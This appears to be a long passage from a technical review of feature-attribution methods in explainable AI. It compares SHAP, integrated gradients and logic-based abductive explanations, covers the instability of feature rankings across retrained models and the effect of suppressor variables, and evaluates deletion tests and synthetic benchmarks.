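Existing methods fail in different ways. SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model, which is zero at $x = 0$, where the user could move in either direction. Integrated gradients can do worse. Suppose the model is $e^{-x^2}$, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to reduce the output by a factor that is achievable from $x = 0$. The attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. Users who interpret it as a direction will move left, but at any $x > \delta$ only moving right helps them. Counterfactual explanations, which return the nearest satisfactory input, always provide recourse when it exists, but they can change abruptly between nearby inputs. If the model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people on opposite sides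 of its center get opposite advice, however close together they are.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that accepts a passport-style photograph if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, gradient methods correctly showed which parts to lighten or darken. For another, every method they tried, including LIME and SHAP, gave almost the same value to all pixels, so following the attribution would not have increased the contrast. The person and background in that picture were equally bright, so the gradient was zero, as it is at $x = 0$ in the example of $x^2$.

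When the goal is recourse, it makes sense to give up robustness first, as Fokkema and colleagues recommend. The set of inputs with more than one nearest satisfactory input usually has zero volume, but anyone close to such an input can still get very different advice after a small change to their own input.

A user can keep both properties by restricting the model. If the inputs that receive the desired decision form a convex set, the point in that set nearest to a given input is unique and changes continuously with the input. In the small network, if the bank approves scores of at least 0.5, the approved inputs are those with $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, which form a convex set because they lie on one side of a straight line. For an applicant at $(0, 0)$, the nearest approved input is $(0.6,\, 0.3)$, and similar applicants get similar advice. Deep networks rarely have such simple decision regions.

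For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues give the exact condition under which both properties are possible. There must be a way to assign workable advice to every input so that the inputs advised "lower" never touch those advised "raise", and a similar condition must hold for inputs that are already satisfactory.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to change the form of the explanation. It could list every direction that works, so that options appear and disappear gradually instead of replacing one another, or it could describe more abstract features. In the photograph example, the advice to increase the contrast applies to every rejected picture, even though the pixels to change differ from picture to picture.

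### One ranking for many trained networks

Caraker and colleagues compare explanations across models instead of across inputs. If the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the small network and the swapped network $\max(0,\, x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$ make identical predictions on them. With a baseline of zeros, however, their Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are $(3/2,\, 1/2)$ and $(1/2,\, 3/2)$. Retraining could produce either network, so the top-ranked feature would depend on chance.

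The theorem concerns rankings by importance, usually the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a test set. It assumes that two equally good models $f$ and $f'$ rank features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. No ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- Faithfulness: the ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's own importance scores do.
- Stability: the ranking is the same for every model.
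- Totality: for any two features, the ranking places one above the other.

To prove this, suppose the ranking is total and stable. Because it is total, it places one of the two features first, say $j$, and because it is stable, it does so for both models. But one of the models gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The theorem as stated holds without totality. Faithfulness to $f$ requires $j$ above $k$, and faithfulness to $f'$ requires the reverse, so a tie is unfaithful to both. Totality matters only under a weaker version of faithfulness, in which the ranking may tie two features but may not reverse a model's order. Caraker and colleagues' proposed remedy relies on this weaker version. Either way, the theorem shows little more than that one order cannot match two opposite orders, and the practical question is how often equally good models disagree.

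Some models in a class must disagree about which of two features is more important if swapping the features leaves the data distribution unchanged and the class also contains a copy of each model with those two inputs swapped. The only exception is when every model gives the two features equal importance. Swapping two real features rarely leaves the distribution exactly unchanged.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The main theorem's only hypothesis is the opposite rankings. Their numerical results for boosted trees, and some of their results about averaging, need further axioms. The whole project has 16. Under one axiom, a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. In their measurements, the ratio of importance to split count varied between features by about 35% for trees with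 one split and 66% for trees of depth six. Writing the proofs in Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms, but Lean cannot show that the axioms describe trained models.

The evidence for neural networks comes from a dataset of breast tumours with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starts and estimated SHAP values with KernelSHAP. They called a pair unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time, and 380 pairs (87%) were unstable. Sampling error in KernelSHAP explains only a small part of this. When they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background examples, 47 pairs were unstable. Larger background samples reduced that number to 18. In a preliminary test on a small language model fine-tuned from five random seeds, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs changed order, but the test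 used attention weights, which are internal quantities of the network and not attributions.

For boosted trees on the tumour data, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. Each random seed also changed which examples were in the test set. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set, the number of unstable pairs fell to 102. They did not report the same check for neural networks, so the 87% may also be too high.

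They then trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, and 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair of correlated features. Since one pair is enough, datasets with many features are more likely to count as unstable. Correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

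Instability also affects explanations of single decisions. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 6,602 loan applicants were rejected. For 43.2% of them, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the bank used.

The remedy, called DASH, averages the importance scores over many separately trained models. In the example with two networks, averaging the Shapley values gives $(1, 1)$, a tie. This gives up totality but keeps stability and the weaker version of faithfulness. The tie is exact only if the ensemble is balanced, as it is here. With 25 randomly trained models, the averages for interchangeable features will almost always differ slightly, and their order still depends on chance. The user therefore needs a statistical test to decide which differences are too small to report, which Caraker and colleagues provide.

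If the features differ slightly in importance, averaging eventually finds the right order, but can take many models. For the two most unstable features of the tumour data, the flip rate was 45% with one boosted-tree model and 30% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so that rate probably comes from a single average. Their own formula implies that reducing the flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models. They also claim that no unbiased method can be more precise than the plain average, which is true if the scores follow a normal distribution, but the median is more precise for some distributions with heavier tails.

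A scientist looking for useful diagnostic measurements can average over many models and accept ties. A bank that has to explain a rejection should explain the network it used, which means giving up stability across models.

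## Should a feature's importance be defined by logic instead?

A customer whose loan the bank approved may want to know which entries on the form were enough to guarantee approval, whatever the values of the others, rather than how the score divides among all the entries. Researchers in logic-based explainability define importance through guarantees of this kind. Some of them argue that Shapley values, even when computed exactly, are misleading about which features matter.

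### Sets of features that guarantee a prediction

A set of features $S$ guarantees the prediction at the input $x$ if every possible input $y$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same prediction:

$$y_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) \approx f(x).$$

For a classifier, $\approx$ means the same class. For a numerical output, it means a difference of at most $\delta$, a tolerance the user chooses. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction, where removing any one feature would break the guarantee.

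*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has a bank balance above 50,000. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

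A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when only they change. To lose the loan, this applicant would need a worse credit score, a smaller balance, and a different age or purpose, so there are two contrastive explanations, each with three features. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so the same features appear in both kinds. These features are logically relevant, and all others are irrelevant. Here, all four features are relevant, but the applicant's phone number would not be.

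A guarantee depends on which inputs count as possible. Suppose the bank approves scores above 0.5 from the small network, and both features lie between 0 and 1. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ guarantees approval, because the score cannot fall below 1 while $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. If $x_2$ could be as low as $-1$, the score could fall to 0, so guaranteeing approval would require fixing both features.

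### A decisive feature with a Shapley value of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a regression tree with two binary features. The tree returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it returns $-1/2$ when $x_2 = 0$ and $3/2$ when $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1,1)$, $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant.

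They compute Shapley values with the expected output as the value function, assuming all four inputs are equally likely. The average output is $3/4$ with neither feature present, 1 with $x_1$, $5/4$ with $x_2$, and 1 with both. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the average by $1/4$. If it comes second, it lowers the average by $1/4$. The two orders have equal weight, so these changes cancel and the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0. Feature $x_2$ adds $1/2$ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is $1/4$.

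The attribution of $x_1$ is zero because two effects cancel. It gets $1/2$ compared with the baseline $(0,0)$ and $-1/2$ compared with $(0,1)$. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which does not require every feature with an attribution of zero to be a null player.

An exact zero is also a coincidence. If the tree returns $a$ at $(0,0)$ and $b$ at $(0,1)$, the Shapley values are

$$\left(\frac{4 - a - 3b}{8},\;\; \frac{b-a}{8}\right),$$

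so the first is zero only if $a + 3b = 4$. The reversed ranking is much less fragile. With $a = -1/2$, feature $x_2$ gets the larger value in absolute terms for every $b$ between 1 and $5/2$. Nor does the example require a tree. On binary inputs, a network with one ReLU unit computes the same function as $\tfrac32 x_1 - \tfrac12 + 2\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$.

One might still blame the few, widely separated outputs. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), the same three researchers answer this with Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. One such model takes two features between 0 and 2 and computes $1 + s\,(x_1 - 1)$, where the slope $s$ depends on the region:

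| | $x_2 \le 1$ | $x_2 \ge 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 1$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 7x_2 - 6$ |
| $x_1 \ge 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 3 - x_2$ |

The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, whatever $x_2$ is. If all inputs are equally likely, the average outputs are again $3/4$, 1, $5/4$ and 1, so the Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are $(0,\, 1/4)$. In other models from the same family, the Shapley value of $x_2$ can be arbitrarily large while that of $x_1$ stays at zero. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth the model so that it has any required number of derivatives.

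Another example uses classifiers whose classes are numbers. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk (Marques-Silva, 2026), compares two decision trees with three features. Both return 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, and they differ only in two other leaves, which return 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 in the first tree and 0.278 in the second. The objection is decisive if the numbers are just names for classes, because averaging them then makes no sense, but if they are quantities such as prices or doses, an attribution ought to change with them.

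### How common the mismatches are

Huang and Marques-Silva first listed such mismatches in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). To see how often they occur, the researchers examined all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, each at all 16 inputs. Marques-Silva reports how many functions have each mismatch for at least one input:

| Mismatch | Functions affected |
|---|---|
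| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature gets zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute value of all | 1.90% |

The most common mismatch is also the least worrying. Consider a function that returns 1 if any of its four features is 1, explained at $(0,0,0,1)$. Only the fourth feature is relevant. If all inputs are equally likely, its Shapley value is about 0.23, and the three irrelevant features get about $-0.06$ each. These negative values are informative, because learning that one of these features is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. The most serious mismatch, in the last row, occurs in only 1,664 of more than a million combinations of function and input. Most of these functions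 are also irregular tables that no one would train a model to compute, so the percentages are weak evidence about real models.

### The same formula with a different game

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that the concept of Shapley values for explainability was "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, put the blame on the value function alone. They keep Shapley's formula but let a coalition be worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. An intermediate proposal uses the probability that the prediction stays the same. For the regression tree, the three games are:

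| Features present | Average output | Probability of the same output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 5/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) | (1, 0) |

The probability version no longer depends on the numbers that label the classes, but according to Marques-Silva, the mismatches for two-class models remain. The guarantee version removes all the mismatches, because a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature never destroys a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its score is 0. A relevant feature belongs to some abductive explanation, and adding it to the other features in that explanation contributes 1, so its score is positive.

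If raising a feature can never turn an approval into a rejection, the worst case for an absent feature is its lowest possible value. The corrected scores of an approved applicant are then the ordinary Shapley values of the decision, with each feature's lowest value as its baseline. For the small network with a threshold of 0.5 and inputs between 0 and 1, both methods give $(1,\, 0)$.

### Scores without Shapley's formula

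Biradar and colleagues had already turned abductive explanations into scores in three other ways. The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature. The Deegan–Packel index does the same but gives each explanation a weight of one divided by its size. The responsibility index is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing the feature. For the loan applicant, they compare with the corrected Shapley values as follows:

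| Score | Age and purpose, each | Credit score and balance, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrected Shapley value | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1 |

The Deegan–Packel index and responsibility differ when a feature belongs to several explanations. If the explanations are $\{1,4\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, feature 4 has a Deegan–Packel index of 1 but a responsibility of $1/2$.

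Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one with a certain set of properties. The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices share three properties. Features in no explanation score 0, the numbering of features doesn't matter, and a feature scores at least as high as another if its explanations include all of the other's. The third property, minimal monotonicity, also applies across different models and inputs. The two indices differ only in the required total of their scores. Deegan–Packel scores must add up to the number of explanations, and Holler–Packel scores to the sum of the counts that define the index, so the Holler–Packel theorem gives little independent reason to prefer that index.

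They also prove that no score with these three properties can always sum to 1. If credit score is the only explanation, it must get 1. Minimal monotonicity makes a feature's score depend only on the explanations that contain it, so credit score must still get 1 when bank balance is a second explanation. Bank balance also gets 1 by the same argument, so the sum is 2. The corrected Shapley value gives each $1/2$, which violates minimal monotonicity. Biradar and colleagues left out the Shapley value partly because, in their view, it does not aggregate abductive explanations. The corrected version does, since the list of explanations determines which coalitions are worth 1.

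Experiments from 2023 tested the indices on a classifier built to deceive SHAP and LIME. It based its decisions on race for realistic inputs, but on two made-up features for unrealistic inputs, which SHAP and LIME often use. SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants in the COMPAS data, while the three indices did so for 87% to 95%. However, the responsibility index also ranked each made-up feature first, often tied with race, for about 61% of defendants. This is probably because a guarantee must hold for unrealistic inputs too.

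### nuSHAP and its comparison with SHAP

Checking a guarantee takes polynomial time for decision trees, but it is a hard verification problem for neural networks. Estimating corrected scores also requires many checks. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that checks guarantees only on a sample of inputs. A coalition passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on the coalition's features gets the same prediction as the explained input. The program then estimates the scores with the sampling method of Castro, Gómez and Tejada.

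In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a model predicts 1 at $(1,1,1,1)$, and the sample contains four inputs with prediction 0: $(0,0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. Feature $x_1$ passes alone because it is 0 in all four. Features $x_2$ and $x_4$ pass together because they are never both 1 in these inputs. The scores are $(2/3,\, 1/6,\, 0,\, 1/6)$. Adding another input to the sample could change them. Marques-Silva and colleagues call such explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

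To compare nuSHAP with SHAP, they explained 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images of handwritten digits (MNIST). They gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature of both rankings, then the top two, and so on up to five, halving the weight at each step. Identical rankings score about 0.97, or 0.94 if there are only four features. They also ranked SHAP's values by absolute size, because corrected scores are never negative. The last column below gives the expected overlap between two random rankings.

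| Dataset | Features | Inputs in the sample | Mean overlap | With absolute values | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 955 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 | 6 | 64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Corral | 6 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Spambase | 57 | 13,654 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Adult | 14 | 68,046 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 9,203 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Spectf | 44 | 36,460 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
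| DNA | 180 | 2,757 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Clean1 | 166 | 3,930 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | 2,961 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2,930 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

How well the two tools agree depends on the dataset. On Iris their rankings mostly agree, and on Spambase the overlap is more than ten times what chance would produce. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is true of MNIST and nearly true of Coil2000, but not of the other datasets.

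The datasets with little overlap are also the ones where nuSHAP is least reliable. Mux6 and Corral have only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them, so passing the check was almost a guarantee. For MNIST, the sample had fewer than four inputs per pixel, and many sets of pixels could pass simply because no sampled input contradicted them.

Marques-Silva takes the low overlaps as proof that SHAP's results are of "very poor quality", but that conclusion assumes nuSHAP's ranking is correct. SHAP ran in its exact mode on the four smallest datasets, so most of the disagreement there must come from the difference between the two definitions, not from errors in estimating Shapley values.

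### Averages or guarantees

SHAP measures how a feature changes the average output, and the corrected score measures how often a feature completes a guarantee. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. Their examples show that SHAP can be misleading in this sense, but a user who wanted to know about average changes has not been misled. The examples do refute the common reading that a SHAP value of zero means the feature has no influence on the prediction.

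Scores based on logical guarantees can fail to reflect the size of a feature's effect. One example is the model $100x_1 + 0.01x_2$ on binary inputs, explained at $(1,1)$. If the output must stay exactly the same, both features are necessary and the corrected scores are $(1/2,\, 1/2)$, although $x_1$ has 10,000 times the effect of $x_2$. A tolerance of 0.01 changes the scores to $(1,\, 0)$. The user must therefore decide in advance which changes matter, and the scores jump when the tolerance crosses a threshold.

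The corrected score also does not account for how likely a change is. Suppose a bank approves everyone with $x_1 = 1$ unless $x_2$, a code from 1 to 1,000, is 7. For an approved applicant, the corrected scores are again $(1/2,\, 1/2)$, because one code in a thousand breaks the guarantee. If both values of $x_1$ are equally likely, and so are all the codes, SHAP gives about 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0.0008 to $x_2$. Someone trying to prove that a safety system cannot fail needs to know about such a rare exception, but most bank applicants do not.

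A compromise is to require only that the prediction hold with high probability. Biradar and colleagues mention such probabilistic abductive explanations as a way to get smaller sets. But a set that meets this requirement can stop meeting it when a feature is added. In the example with four features explained at $(0,0,0,1)$, the output is 1 with probability 0.94 when no feature is present, but 0.88 when the first one is. With a threshold of 0.9, the empty set passes and $\{1\}$ fails, so the argument that corrected scores agree with relevance no longer applies.

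In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated the objections that other value functions exist and that their examples are artificial. They answered the second by citing the number of counterexamples and early experiments on publicly available classifiers. Neither the counterexamples nor the experiments show that a user should prefer guarantees to averages.

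He and Shaposhnik (2025), quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge the criticism but defend SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in published discoveries. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigor, and they want the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP reassessed. Their examples justify rechecking any study that treated a small SHAP value as proof that a feature was irrelevant to a prediction, but don't cast the same doubt on studies that used SHAP to measure average changes in a model's output.

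## Can an attribution be correct without knowledge of the data?

Averages and logical guarantees both describe how a model responds to its inputs. Many users, like the biologist searching for relevant genes, also want to learn about the world. In a 2026 paper in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Haufe and colleagues argue that users cannot learn this from an attribution computed from the model alone. They call axioms such as sensitivity "meaningful sanity checks" that do not establish what a correct explanation is. Their main evidence is a model that predicts perfectly but whose attributions assign importance to a feature unrelated to the target.

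### A feature that only removes noise

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model compares a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for their age. Age is then a suppressor variable, like breakfast in the diabetes example.

Haufe and colleagues reduce this situation to the equation $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the target and $X_2$ is independent of it. Adding the two features recovers $Y$ exactly, so the best linear model is $f = x_1 + x_2$. Let $Y$ and $X_2$ each be $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance. If both are 1, the input is $(0, 1)$ and the output is 1. Both features average 0, so we can use $(0,0)$ as the baseline:

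| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME with random noise | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline or marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every method gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution, and integrated gradients and the first two kinds of Shapley value give it all of the attribution. For a linear model with a fixed baseline, completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom together require this result.

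Conditional Shapley values use the data but still credit $x_2$. When $X_1 = 0$, the target is equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$, and learning that $X_2 = 1$ shows that it is $1$. Feature $x_2$ therefore contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second.

### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is related to the target. Later papers call this the statistical association property. A method has it if every statistically significant non-zero attribution $e_j$ implies that feature and target are dependent:

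$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

The condition works in only one direction, so a method that returns zero for every feature also satisfies it. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the condition necessary but not sufficient.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which methods have the property in a slightly more realistic example. The target is again $-1$ or $1$. Feature $x_1$ is the target plus noise, and $x_2$ is noise only. The two noise terms follow a normal distribution with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier uses $x_2$ to estimate the noise in $x_1$ and subtracts the estimate. Up to a positive factor, it is

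$$f(x) = x_1 - \kappa x_2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

In one of their illustrations, $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, which gives $\kappa \approx 1.01$. The suppressor then has a slightly larger weight than the only informative feature. With that positive factor left out, the methods treat the suppressor as follows:

| Method | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and LIME up to a constant factor | $-\kappa$ |
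| Shapley value, marginal | $-\kappa x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients | $-\kappa (x_2 - x_2')$ |
| Shapley value, conditional | $\tfrac12\bigl(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_1]\bigr)$ |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling the feature) | $2c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 0 |
| FIRM (standard deviation of $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_2]$) | 0 |

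The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model. The corrected formula in the table leads to the same conclusion unless $x_2$ equals its baseline value.

Pattern and FIRM return zero because the classifier has subtracted everything related to $x_2$, so its output no longer varies with $x_2$ across the data. This works only if the model has learned this subtraction. Suppose the model in the earlier example were $f = x_1$, which equals $Y - X_2$. The covariance of this output with $X_2$ is $-1$, so Pattern credits $X_2$, which is unrelated to the target and unused by the model. Haufe and colleagues say that Pattern and its extensions have the association property under well-defined conditions, and this example shows that the quality of the model is one of them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear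 Models* (2025) extends Pattern to single predictions of non-linear models.

The association property also has a weakness, because it considers one feature at a time. Let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone is related to $Y$, but together they determine it. A method with the association property must give both coins zero attribution. It would likewise miss genes that cause a disease in combination but are individually unrelated to it, and finding such genes is one of the uses of attribution that Haufe and colleagues want to support.

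Martin and Haufe accept that looking at single features is not enough. The coins show this, but the paper's own example, the product of two features that are 0 or 1, does not, because each feature is related to the product. Their causal method, cc-Shapley, credits both coins. They prove that it gives zero to every feature with no open path to the target in the causal graph. This is the same as the association property only if every feature with an open path is also statistically related to the target. Both coins have open paths, but neither coin alone is related to the target.

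### The model does use the suppressor

An explanation of $f = x_1 + x_2$ that gives $x_2$ zero is wrong about $f$, because raising either entry by 1 raises the output by 1. Suppose the device that measures $X_2$ breaks and always records 0. The model then outputs $X_1$, which is 0 for half of all inputs. If the model guesses in those cases, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An engineer who had read that $x_2$ was unimportant would not expect this drop, and might have deleted the feature to save money.

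The same function can be the best model for very different data. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and $Y$ is their sum, the best model is again $x_1 + x_2$, but now both features are related to the target. An explanation of the function must be the same in both cases, so a method that credits $x_2$ in only one case is also explaining the data. Haufe and colleagues argue instead that nobody can interpret the weights without knowing the data, because identical weights can combine evidence in one dataset and cancel noise in another.

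The two sides disagree less about the facts than about the question. In 2021, Wilming and colleagues defined one set of features that influence the model and another set that are related to the target, and put the suppressor only in the former. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know what the model uses. Their claim that common uses of attribution all require the association property is therefore too broad. Different questions call for different answers about $X_2$:

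| Question | Credit $X_2$ should get | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries can change the output? | Non-zero | The model |
| Do outputs differ between groups with different $X_2$? | Zero | The model and the data |
| Which features are related to the target? | Zero | The data |
| Which features could someone change to alter the target? | Zero | The causes of the target |

An audit for discrimination may need the answers to both of the first two questions. Let $X_2$ be an applicant's sex, $X_1$ a test score that is biased against one sex, and $Y$ the applicant's ability. The model corrects the bias, so its outputs have the same distribution for both sexes. If an auditor sees the credit for sex and orders the employer to remove $x_2$, the model becomes $f = x_1$. Its average is $-1$ for one sex and $1$ for the other, so the removal creates the disparity the auditor wanted to prevent.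 But the original model gives different outputs for two applicants who have the same test score and differ in sex. If the rules forbid that, the auditor needs to see the credit for $x_2$.

Someone checking a dataset for shortcuts also needs both kinds of information. Suppose a watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class. An attribution of the function can show that the network's output depends on the watermark, while the data show that the watermark is related to the class. Neither shows whether the relation will hold in new pictures, which depends on why the watermark is there.

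Scientists looking for causes can use the association property to exclude suppressors, but not symptoms or other effects of the target. The property can also exclude real causes, as in the coin example. Association is therefore a reason to investigate a feature further, not evidence that changing it would help.

### Why deletion tests reward credit to suppressors

Deletion tests are the removal tests from the first section, and researchers usually interpret a fast fall in the score as a sign of faithfulness. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked features first, and a fast rise in the score counts in the attribution's favor.

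At the input $(0,1)$ in the suppressor example, deleting $x_2$ first lowers the score from 1 to 0. Deleting $x_1$ first does not change the score, because the value of $x_1$ is already 0. The test therefore favors an attribution that ranks the suppressor first over one that ranks the informative feature first.

The same happens across a whole dataset. In the example with normally distributed noise, Wilming and colleagues calculate that setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the mean squared error by $c^2 s_1^2$, if we again leave out the positive factor. With the values above, the error rises from 0.288 to 0.8. Some tests retrain the model after each deletion to avoid showing it unfamiliar inputs, but this does not solve the problem. In the example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, $x_2$ still appears important because no model that uses only $x_1$ can exceed 75% accuracy.

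These results correctly describe what the model needs, but they mislead a researcher who takes a good deletion score as evidence that the highlighted features are related to the target. It is also unclear whether deletion tests accurately measure even the model's use of features. Researchers can check this only with a network whose use of features they already know.

### A network with weights set by hand

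A network trained on artificial pictures in which only certain objects determine the class may still ignore some of those objects. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one that reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the picture, although objects in the center were also relevant. They therefore built by hand a 17-layer network with 675,033 parameters that finds the most common color among several patches.

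For each target color, ReLU units $I_R$, $I_G$ and $I_B$ output 1 if a pixel's red, green or blue value, respectively, matches the target's, and 0 otherwise. The unit $\max(0,\, I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$ is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a color adds the same amount to that color's score, and once the scores are converted to probabilities, pixels of the other target colors lower that color's probability.

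Zhang and colleagues compared attributions with these known contributions using the F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant area that the attribution covers. They set the pass mark at 0.5. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, highlighted the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME passed or failed depending on the program used to divide the picture into regions. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline but passed with one that matched the dark grey background.

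The last result partly follows from the design. The background color does not affect the network's output, so replacing a patch with that color removes exactly the patch's contribution. Photographs rarely have such a color.

The network also allowed a test of the tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the known contributions, ranked them again by three removal-based metrics, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They then repeated this with extra channels that made the network respond unpredictably to colors outside its design, as a trained network may do with unfamiliar inputs:

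| Metric | Correlation, no unpredictable responses | With unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-$n$ | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The rankings covered only a few methods, so the correlations are rough. Still, the insertion test's ranking was unrelated to the correct one once the network reacted to unfamiliar colors. Tests that remove features can therefore give wrong results about how a model uses them, even when the question doesn't involve the target.

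### Benchmarks from 2026

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) evaluates trained networks but takes the correct attribution from the network's behavior instead of the design of the data. It starts from FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. A part's importance is the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. The FunnyBirds training data includes birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an input unlike those the model was trained on.

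They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and turned each outline into a time series of distances from its center. A third dataset is a table with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's importance in this dataset is the change in output when its value falls by one step.

They compared nine methods. The table shows how much each method's distribution of importance overlapped with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement and a dash means that they did not test the method on that dataset:

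| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
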